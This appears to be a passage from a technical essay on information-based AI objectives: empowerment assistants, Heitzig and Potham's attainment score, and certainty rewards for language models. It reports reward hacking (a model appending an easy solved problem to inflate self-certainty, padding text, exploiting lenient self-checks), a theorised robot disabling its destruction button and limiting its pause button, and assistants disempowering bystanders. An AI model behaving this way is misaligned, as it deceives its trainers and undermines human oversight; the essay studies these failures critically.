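A user's empowerment can also rise when someone else loses control. Suppose a hallway has a switch at each end, and its lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Ann sets one switch and Ben sets the other. Neither can see what the other has done, and Ben is as likely to choose up as down. Whatever Ann does, the lamp comes on half the time, so her capacity is zero. If her assistant jams Ben's switch, her switch alone determines whether the lamp is on, and her capacity is 1 bit.

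If Ben sets his switch first, the assistant could tell Ann its position. This would give her the same 1 bit as jamming the switch, and Ben could go on using it, but the objective gives the assistant no reason to prefer telling her. Adding Ben's empowerment to the objective doesn't help. If Ann's choices are as random as his, he has zero bits both before and after the assistant jams his switch, so their total still rises from 0 to 1. The assistant would have a reason to leave Ben alone only if its model included something else he could do that jamming the switch would prevent.

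Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used simulations to test how helping one person affects a bystander. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a target square, and when one of them gets there, a new target appears elsewhere. The assistant learns to help only the user. The researchers say the assistant has disempowered the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three steps is lower than it would be if the assistant acted at random.

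The experiment tested four kinds of assistant, each on 100 generated layouts. Each assistant either maximised the user's empowerment or inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows how often each kind disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
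| Move any box, without occupying a square | 31% | 58% |
| The same, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues report that disempowerment occurs in 27–96% of environments across both objectives, and in 27–56% when the assistant maximises empowerment. The paper counts any decrease as disempowerment, so an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to hinder her would score about 50%. The results for empowerment therefore show that harm to bystanders is common, but not that it is the usual outcome. They also don't measure how much control the bystander loses.

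The researchers found several causes of disempowerment in the layouts where it was greatest. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and then stayed on the target for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull made a narrow gap between boxes and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The user's targets never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to let the bystander out.

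Freezing the bystander is the closest thing in these experiments to jamming Ben's switch, but the assistant that maximised empowerment made little use of it. Its rate with that ability was 27%, the lowest in the table. The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so they think it allowed for her movements instead of suppressing them. An assistant that recalculated the user's control with the bystander held still might behave differently. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out what the hallway example suggests.

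In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. With the sum, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets. It is not obvious how much weight each person should get. In a public place, the assistant would also need information about what every passer-by can do.

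### Chance and commitment

The example also works with a random device in place of Ben. Suppose Ann bets on heads or tails, and the only outcome counted is whether she wins. With a fair coin, she wins half the time whatever she does, so her capacity is zero. If her assistant secretly swaps in a two-headed coin and tells her, she can win or lose as she likes. Her capacity rises to 1 bit, so the assistant is rewarded even though it has ruined the game.

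Some kinds of chance don't lower capacity, as with the copper and silver coins, but chance never raises it. An assistant rewarded for a person's capacity always gains by giving them control of something random, but people who play cards or open a wrapped present generally don't want that control.

People also make choices that reduce their later options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer holiday destinations to choose from. They say that an assistant should not obstruct such a decision, but their objective could reward it for doing so. A student who can still enter any of 16 professions has 4 bits of choice, and if she trains for one and can't switch, she has 0 bits. An assistant rewarded for her total empowerment over time does better if she never chooses. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every state remains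 reachable.

### Scoring what a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace capacity with a score based on goals. The assistant still doesn't need to know what a person wants. It has a list of goals that people might have and a model of how she would act if she pursued each of them. For each goal $g$, it estimates the probability $C_g$ that she would reach it, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

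$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is a number greater than 1. If she can be sure of reaching any of $k$ goals, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits.

This deals with the first two problems. In the hall with four rooms, unlocking the doors gives a score of 2 bits. Locking them makes every $C_g$ zero, so the score goes to minus infinity, however many switches are on the wall. With $\zeta = 2$, the interface that works 90% of the time scores 0.70 bits, and the score of the scrambled one also goes to minus infinity.

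Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. The score has to treat all goals alike, ignore goals that a person has no chance of reaching, and add up across situations that don't affect one another. Under another condition, reliability preference, the score has to rise if probability moves from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach, so $\zeta$ must be greater than 1. They recommend 2, partly because scores over $k$ possible outcomes then range symmetrically from $-\log_2 k$ to $\log_2 k$.

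The reliability condition also makes the score higher when outcomes are more certain. The table compares the score with capacity when each possible outcome is a separate goal, excluding any goal the present state already meets.

| What the person has | Capacity | Attainment, $\zeta = 1$ | Attainment, $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two sure outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A choice between two coins to toss, with four possible outcomes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
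| One sure outcome, whatever she does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four equally likely outcomes, whatever she does | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Whichever coin she prefers, she can reach each of the four outcomes only half the time. With an exponent of 2, the sum is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, and its logarithm is zero. Heitzig and Potham intend this result, and say that a person with two certain outcomes to choose from should count as more powerful than one with two coin tosses. They also show that, for a perfectly rational person in a one-step choice like these, the score is never less than the largest value of

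$$I(A;S) - (\zeta - 1)H(S \mid A),$$

which is mutual information with an extra penalty for randomness.

The last two rows are harder to defend. The person has no influence in either, yet an assistant would earn 2 bits by replacing a draw among four outcomes with the same outcome every time. In a lottery with 1,024 equally likely numbers, it would earn 10 bits by making the same number come up every time. Counting a goal that the present state already meets would shrink these gains, but not reverse them. The assistant's score is supposed to measure a person's power, but it creates an incentive similar to that of the agents that minimise surprise.

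The condition has a similar effect on the choice between goals. If a person has an even chance of reaching either of two towns, her score is −1 bit. If she is sure to reach the first but can't reach the second, her score rises to 0 bits. An assistant running an unreliable bus service to both towns would therefore cancel one route to make the other reliable, even if half the passengers wanted to go to the town it dropped.

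### What such an assistant would do

An assistant of this kind also takes human error into account. A robot that maximises capacity would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that theirs would offer about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options to a person with consistency $\beta$, because she makes more mistakes with a longer menu. For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is 19 options. By their model of her mistakes, she would pick the option she wanted only 53% of the time. With five options she would pick correctly 83% of the time, but the score would fall from 2.40 bits to 1.80. The longer menu may be better for someone browsing in a library, but it would be a poor way to lay out the controls of a car.

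The robot also asks for confirmation. If the person gives the wrong command one time in ten and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, asking her once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because of the delay. The robot eventually obeys, even when the choice is irreversible, because otherwise she could never attain that goal. This is an improvement on an assistant whose objective favors her staying undecided.

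Other consequences are less welcome. The robot will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working only if it doesn't expect people to press it too often. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot leaves the button working only if it expects her to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven. Heitzig and Potham add that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

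Their objective covers everybody and not just one user. It combines the scores of all the people affected into

$$P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. With $\xi = 3$, taking one person's last bit of choice can never be worthwhile if the only benefit is more power for seven others who already have 1 bit each, however much they gain. An assistant with this objective would have a strong reason to let the trapped bystander out of her corner, provided that getting out is on its list of goals.

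### Who writes the list of goals

A good list of goals could restore some of what the score leaves out. If the list includes "having played a fair game", a person can reach that goal with certainty as long as nobody tampers with the coin, so tampering lowers the assistant's score. But somebody has to think of including that goal. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals leaves room for error and manipulation, because a list may divide some goals much more finely than others. If it has 100 entries for different kinds of tea and one for seeing a doctor, stocking the tea cabinet is worth 6.64 bits and calling the doctor is worth none. If tea had only one entry, both actions would be worth the same.

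They consider avoiding the choice by making every possible state of the world a goal. In the hall with four rooms, this brings back the original problem because every pattern of switches becomes a goal. If we ignore delay, freeing the switches scores 6 bits and unlocking the doors scores 2.32, the same as when we counted the final states.

They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights by watching her. The doctor would then count for more when she is ill. This is probably the most natural fix, but it requires the assistant to infer what people want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

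An assistant that helps to build its own model of the world could also adopt a list of goals that makes its score look good. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking", and it is one reason they want the robot to favour higher-scoring actions rather than always take the highest-scoring one. They have yet to test their approach in practice, and they call for independent attempts to break it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues agree that a robot maximising attainment can game the choice of goals, and say that a companion manuscript covers this failure and a possible fix. They don't claim that capacity, goal revelation or attainment is a safe objective by itself.

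They propose a more modest use for these quantities, which is to monitor how much control the users of a system have without rewarding the system for it. Let $\bar P$ be the share of sessions in which users achieve the goal they were pursuing, and $\bar K$ the average number of goals, out of $N$, that a session achieves whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Then goal revelation is at least

$$\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

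An operator can estimate both numbers from logs if the logs record what each user was trying to do. With four possible tasks and one completed per session, a service that completes the right task 80% of the time reveals at least 0.96 bits. At 40%, the minimum falls to 0.08 bits. But it rises to 0.42 bits if the service always completes a wrong task. The operator therefore also has to check whether $\bar P$ is above or below 25%, the rate expected by chance.

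## Rewarding a language model for its own certainty

Training a language model to solve problems usually requires an answer key. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the key. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) points out that these keys are expensive and become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability.

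In 2025 several groups rewarded language models for their own certainty instead of for matching an answer key. They reasoned that a fairly capable model is more often right when it is sure. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student in an exam who can't look anything up and can only revise her answer until she feels certain enough. This reward is the opposite of the bonuses that other researchers give language models for surprising answers. It also resembles the reward that sends an agent into a dark room, because the model can increase its reward just by writing more predictably.

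### Four ways to measure certainty

The first measure is token entropy. At each step $t$ of a response, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and this distribution $p_t$ has an entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues reward a response of $T$ tokens with

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added up the entropies instead of averaging them. They also tested the log probability of the whole response as a reward, which on average equals minus the entropy over all the responses the model might write.

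Token entropy includes uncertainty about wording. A model that gives the same answer in a hundred different phrasings has high token entropy but no uncertainty about the answer. Entropy over final answers ignores phrasing, and *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimises this entropy after grouping answers by meaning. According to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, this method rewards each response by the share of the model's other attempts that fall in the same group.

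Self-certainty compares the model's forecast with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, define it as

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(U\,\|\,p_t).$$

The order of the two distributions changes what the divergence measures. The reverse divergence, $D(p_t\,\|\,U)$, is the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy, so maximising it is the same as minimising entropy. $D(U\,\|\,p_t)$ weights every token equally and depends mostly on how small the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. The table gives both measures, in bits, for one step with a vocabulary of four tokens.

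| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 2 | 0 |
| One at 97%, three at 1% | 0.24 | 2.99 |
| Two at almost 50%, two at one in a million | 1.00 | 8.47 |

The model is most certain in the second row by entropy, but in the third by self-certainty. In the third row, two tokens have similar probabilities and the others have almost none.

The last measure is agreement with the majority. In 2025 Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which the model answers a question several times and each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike entropy, the average reward doesn't depend on how the other answers are distributed. If six of ten responses agree, it is 0.6 whether the other four share one answer (an entropy of 0.97 bits) or give four different ones (1.77 bits). But the average reward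 is highest when all the responses agree, which is also when entropy is lowest. If the right answer and a wrong one exchanged probabilities, all four measures would stay the same.

### The early gains

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained several small models on school and competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. They also tested rival rewards on one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used their own code for the majority agreement and random rewards, and the published code for self-certainty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

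| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Correct answer format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority agreement | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
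| Low token entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Rewarding low entropy gave the best average score, mostly because of AIME, a set of only 30 hard competition problems. Except on GSM8K, the model trained on the test questions, without seeing the answers. GSM8K has separate training and test problems, and rewarding low entropy barely improved this model's score there. It did help a weaker model, Mistral-7B, whose GSM8K score rose from 38.1% to 49.2%. A reward based on format alone brought Mistral-7B to 39.3%.

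Agarwal and colleagues used 35,000 mathematics problems and 25,000 programming problems, all without answers. Rewarding low token entropy raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%. Two standard methods that used an answer key reached 42.1% and 43.9%. The same reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average only from 19.6% to 19.9%, while training with an answer key raised it to 25.6%. On a test of individual values, where a model predicts from a person's earlier statements whether she would agree with a new one, the best of their entropy methods raised accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.3%.

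Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its score on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% when it was rewarded for self-certainty, and to 63.6% when it was rewarded for either majority agreement or matching an answer key. On a programming test, the self-certainty reward raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the answer-key reward did not improve it.

### A model that is right 40% of the time

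Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. Its final answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropy would fall to zero if the model always gave the right answer or always gave the wrong one, so both would receive the maximum reward. But a model that learns in small steps will probably end up with the wrong answer, because to reach the right one it would first have to pass through 50%, where the entropy rises to 1 bit. Rewarding agreement with the majority pushes the model the same way, since the wrong answer has the majority among three responses 65% of the time.

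He et al. analyse majority agreement when a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its previous version. If each round of training ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the effect when this factor is 2 and the wrong answer wins every vote.

| Round | Wrong answer | Entropy | Accuracy |
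|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0.97 | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.81 | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 0.59 | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.39 | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.24 | 4% |
| Limit | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Actual training takes only part of each step. He and colleagues prove that the model still converges to the answer that was most common at the start, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. They call this sharpening. If that answer is wrong, asking the model again eventually stops helping. At the start, someone who asked the question eight times would get the right answer at least once 98% of the time, but in the limit she would never get it.

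Sharpening can also raise accuracy. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 problems and 40% of the time on each of 30 others, for an average of 54%. If it learns to always give its most common answer to each problem, it gets 70% right. It has learned no new answers, and sampling the original model many times on each problem and taking the most common answer would give almost the same score. If the sizes of the two groups were swapped, sharpening would lower accuracy from 46% to 30%.

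To see how often training changes a model's answer, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. It switched from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

### What the model writes as it becomes certain

A model can lower the average entropy of a solution without becoming more certain of its answer. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits. If the model adds 900 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 bits each, the average falls to about 0.06 bits, so rewarding low average entropy encourages padding. Rewarding low total entropy encourages short answers instead, because extra tokens can never reduce the total.

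He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, while rewards based on average entropy made them repetitive. Training with self-certainty or majority agreement as the reward deteriorated more slowly. Zhao and colleagues found that an entropy reward eventually made Qwen2.5-1.5B produce the same character whatever the prompt. With the larger Qwen2.5-3B, entropy and self-certainty rewards led to similar peak accuracy, but accuracy then declined steadily under entropy and held up under self-certainty.

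Rewarding self-certainty can also fail. When Zhao and colleagues measured it with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This raised the score because the copy was certain about the easy added problem, but accuracy on the real problems collapsed. Measuring self-certainty with the model in training avoided this, but some larger models also began answering unrelated problems until the researchers simplified the instructions and made the updates smaller. Most of the main training runs lasted only 50 to 117 updates.

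Majority agreement rules out some of these tricks because it scores only the final answer. In He and colleagues' tests, it matched or beat training with an answer key at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned the settings of five methods, and nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Shafayat and colleagues, had already described this pattern, and Ding reports that in their most extreme case the model gave the same answer to every problem.

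*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong majority answers as the main cause of the sharp drop in performance. The share of correct majority answers fell steadily before the drop, as the model learned from its errors and then made more of them. When the researchers excluded problems with wrong majority answers, training remained stable. This supports their explanation, but identifying which problems to exclude requires an answer key.

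Training can also stop certainty from being useful as a warning. Before training, anyone who asked the question several times would see the 60–40 split and know to doubt the answer. Afterwards, the model gives the wrong answer every time. Prabhudesai and colleagues accept that a model can be confidently wrong and that their method could then "fail catastrophically". However, Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH500 better after their short training runs than after training with an answer key, so certainty doesn't seem to stop being useful immediately.

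### Why more problems can make the collapse worse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's most common answer to each problem. Every run lasted 600 updates. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else, whereas a large set forces general changes. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

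Ding proposes a mechanism that also explains why a model might end up giving one answer to everything. Imagine $N$ yes-or-no problems, half of which the model leans towards answering "yes" and half "no". The log-odds of answering "yes" to problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is a general preference for "yes" shared by all the problems, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared preference affects each one. If the model answers each problem three times and training rewards the majority, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to

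$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the current probability of "yes". At first the pushes towards "yes" and "no" cancel in $v$. But if chance tips $v$ slightly towards "yes", the problems that lean that way push harder and those that lean towards "no" push less hard, so $v$ moves further. This happens as long as the model is undecided, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%.

Each $u_i$ receives only one $N$th of the training, while $v$ receives a contribution from every problem. A larger set therefore gives the shared preference more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In Ding's simulations, the model collapses to a single answer when

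$$\lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F(p_0)} > 2.6,$$

approximately, where $p_0$ is the initial probability of the preferred answer and $F_{\max}$ is about 0.096. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the model starts with 60–40 preferences, collapse takes about 370 problems. With 55–45 preferences, it takes only about 190. If every preference starts above 79%, this simple model never collapses, however large the set.

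Ding also tested the idea in a small Transformer, the type of network used for language models. Removing the shared preference prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory was less successful at forecasting, because its predictions from the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

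An obvious repair is a bonus for varied answers across different problems. Suppose the basic reward is low entropy in the answer $A$ to each question $Q$, and the bonus has equal weight. The total is then

$$H(A) - H(A \mid Q) = I(Q;A),$$

the mutual information between question and answer. A model that gives every question the same answer now scores zero. But one that answers each question with the solution to the next question on the list scores as highly as one that gets everything right. Ding's version adds a bonus of this kind to majority agreement. In the Transformer, it prevented the drift towards a single answer, but the problems then drifted together in another way, and accuracy still suffered.

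### Whether the model learns anything new

Sharpening suggests that the gains come from what the model already knew, and results with random rewards partly support this. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet in the experiments of Prabhudesai and colleagues they raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average by 2.6 percentage points. That was as much as rewarding the correct format, and about a third of the gain from rewarding low entropy. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, is the best-known study of this effect. Ding summarises it as showing that even random or spurious rewards can help some base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. The effect is unreliable even within the Qwen family, since Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B.

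Rewarding a model for uncertainty can also help at first. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier finding that rewarding higher entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 by 27.4%. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on this objective alone eventually collapses. If raising and lowering entropy can both help models of the same family, greater certainty can't be the only reason for the improvement.

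Part of the early gains comes from models learning to present answers properly or to attempt the task at all. In one programming example from Zhao and colleagues, the model at first repeated a placeholder from the instructions. By the 30th update it was writing programs, and by the 40th it had a correct one. According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, attributes the early gains to learning the right format and the later decline to the loss of transitional words that help the model reason.

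A model can also gain from greater certainty without any training. Agarwal and colleagues lowered the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions as it wrote by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. Its average mathematics score rose from 19.6% to 23.1%, a larger gain than any of their entropy-based training methods achieved for that model. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from training on a single unlabelled example for about ten updates. The researchers had removed test material from the data they used to train their 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain the gains. But one problem without an answer can't teach a model much mathematics, so the skill must have come mainly from its earlier training.

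Rewarding a model for certainty on one problem can also change its answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, the model began to correctly answer two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Before training, it had already tended to be most certain about those two when it was right. Training seems to have taught the model a general preference for confident answers, which helped on problems where its confident answers were usually correct.

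### When certainty is a good guide, and for how long

Certainty works best as a reward when the model is already capable and its most common answers are mostly right. Small training sets also help. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of a competition test, rewarding agreement with the majority answer, accuracy rose and then levelled off without collapsing. They consider such test-time training a safe use of the reward.

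But "safe" here means that the model's general ability survives. Another experiment used 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training improved the model's scores on two separate tests, but its majority answers to the 32 problems soon became wrong every time and increasingly unanimous. Someone who used test-time training to solve those 32 problems would get worse answers.

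The useful period varies between models. A study by He and colleagues measured how many updates seven models lasted before fewer than 1% of their rewards agreed with those from an answer key. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the count ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with a key, so the count could help engineers choose which model to train. The test needs an answer key to check the rewards, although the researchers say it needs no correct answers. An engineer without a key would have to recognise the collapse from some sign other than the reward, which keeps rising. Agarwal and colleagues stopped their reinforcement-learning runs early by checking a validation set. If that check used known answers, their method still depended on a small answer key.

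A short period of training on self-certainty can prepare a model for training with an answer key. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass on self-certainty and then one with an answer key, and it scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the key. Averaging the two training signals throughout did slightly worse than using the key alone.

He and colleagues expect more from rewards based on checking the work. In their test, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether its own expression was correct. Around the 200th update, the model began to exploit its own lenient judgements, and the accuracy of the reward fell before recovering. The model ended with much higher accuracy than under an entropy reward. This reward needs no answer key, but it depends on what the answer means, because an expression that misses the target is wrong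 however certain the model is.

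## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven objectives by the world or behaviour that scores highest on each and by how well researchers have established each failure.

| Case | Quantity rewarded | What scores highest | Effect on randomness | Evidence of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Surprisal of the next observation | Watching a television that stays unpredictable | Seeks it | Experiments |
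| Avoiding surprise | Minus the surprisal | A view that never changes, from hiding or from stopping whatever moves | Avoids or removes it | Experiments with objects and game characters; only argued for people |
| Learning | Compression progress | Random-looking data, followed by the key | Seeks it if a later discovery explains it | Argued, with calculations |
| Forecasting | Logarithmic score | A nearly certain outcome that the forecast helped to cause | Removes it | Proved in a model; related behaviour in simulations |
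| An agent's own control | Empowerment, or information between skills and states | Many outcomes to choose from, however trivial | Removes noise that masks its actions, ignores the rest | Proved for missing skills; argued for trivial ones |
| A person's control | Capacity from her actions to later events | Many working switches, whether or not she has a use for them | The same, and other people can count as noise | Proved in a model; harm to bystanders in simulations |
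| A model's certainty | Minus the entropy of its output | The same answer every time, right or wrong | Removes it from the model's own output | Experiments |

Information gain, the other reward for learning, ignores irreducible randomness, and the case against it is also an argument from the formula.

In most of the experiments, researchers deliberately included an opportunity for the wrong outcome, such as a television with a remote control or an action that freezes moving objects. These experiments show that an agent will take the opportunity, but not how often one arises elsewhere. Some failures occurred without a planted opportunity, including agents firing their guns in ordinary mazes and language models settling on their own wrong answers.

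### Renaming the outcomes

Mutual information is the same for the obedient lamp and the reversed one, and so is every other information measure on discrete variables. The proof is short. Let $X$ have probabilities $p(x)$, and let $\pi$ give every outcome a new name without giving two outcomes the same one. The renamed variable takes the value $\pi(x)$ with probability $p(x)$, so

$$H(\pi(X)) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) = H(X).$$

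The sum has the same terms as before, perhaps in a different order. Mutual information works the same way. Renaming the states $S$ gives each joint probability $p(a,s)$ a new label and leaves its size alone, so

$$I(A;\pi(S)) = \sum_{a,s} p(a,s)\log_2\frac{p(a,s)}{p(a)\,p(s)} = I(A;S).$$

Channel capacity is the largest value of this sum over all input distributions, so it stays the same too. So does the KL divergence, if the same renaming applies to both distributions. Any formula that combines these quantities gives the same score before and after the renaming. Code length can change only slightly, because a compressor can undo a renaming by storing the list of new names once. Swapping "cure" and "kill" throughout a long medical history adds a few bits at most.

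Renaming the outcomes does not change what people want. Suppose four outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to someone. The table gives the expected value when the most likely outcome is the best, when it is the worst, and averaged over all 24 ways of matching the probabilities to the outcomes.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Best matching | Worst matching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
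| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 1.5 |

Lowering the entropy makes the result more extreme, but not better or worse on average across all the ways of assigning the probabilities to the outcomes. This is because each probability is paired with each outcome equally often. A designer who rewards low entropy is therefore relying on something else, such as the model's earlier training or the layout of the game, to give the high probability to a good outcome.

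Some purposes do not depend on the names of outcomes, and an information measure can serve them. An explorer who has seen 90 of 100 rooms has still seen 90 after someone renumbers the doors. This is why researchers could do so much about the noisy television using probabilities alone. Similarly, a forecast that equals the true chance still does after "run" and "no run" change places, although the swap changes whether depositors keep their savings. Scoring rules can therefore be designed to favour honest forecasts without favouring the forecast under which the bank survives. Curing a patient, reaching the room a person wants and giving the right answer all depend on names, so no repair that uses only probabilities can guarantee them.

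### Holding the information constant

Machine learning offers a direct test of this invariance. Some researchers train encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, to maximise mutual information. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) asked whether mutual information explains why those numbers are useful. They note that mutual information stays the same under any smooth, reversible change to either variable, so the invariance holds for continuous measurements as well as names. The entropy of a continuous quantity can change. For example, recording a robot's position in millimetres instead of metres adds about 10 bits.

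In one experiment, researchers cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, encoded each half separately, and trained the encoders to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between the two encoded halves. They first used encoders that are reversible by design, so the original pixels can be recovered from the output. Because these encoders lose no information, the true mutual information between the encoded halves was the same whatever the encoders' settings, and every setting maximised it.

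To measure how useful the encodings were, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, to identify the digit from its encoded top half. On raw pixels, the classifier was right about 85% of the time. Ordinary networks trained with the correct labels reached about 94%. Over 20 runs, training the reversible encoders raised both the estimated mutual information and the classifier's accuracy, although the true mutual information could not change. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same design to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. Accuracy fell well below the raw-pixel level, while the mutual information remained at its maximum.

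This is a small test on simple images, and its result depends on using a linear classifier. A more powerful program could learn to undo an awkward encoding, but an encoder is meant to make that unnecessary. Tschannen and colleagues compare the bad encoder to lossless compression. A compressed picture file contains everything in the picture, yet a linear classifier would probably do badly on its bits.

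Designers of such methods already take their purpose into account. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) introduces Deep InfoMax, which can train an encoder to maximise information about the whole image or about parts of it, and can also push the encoder's output towards a chosen distribution. Both choices depend on what the encoder is for.

### Optimising an estimate

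The true mutual information stayed the same in the first experiment, so the improvement had to come from the estimate. The estimators use an additional network, called a critic, that learns to tell matching halves from mismatched ones. A more flexible critic can get closer to the true value, but encoders trained with the most flexible critic barely beat raw pixels, and those trained with simpler critics did clearly better. The type of encoder also mattered. When the researchers held the estimate at the same value for two types, the one designed for images did clearly better, although both reached about 94% when trained with labels.

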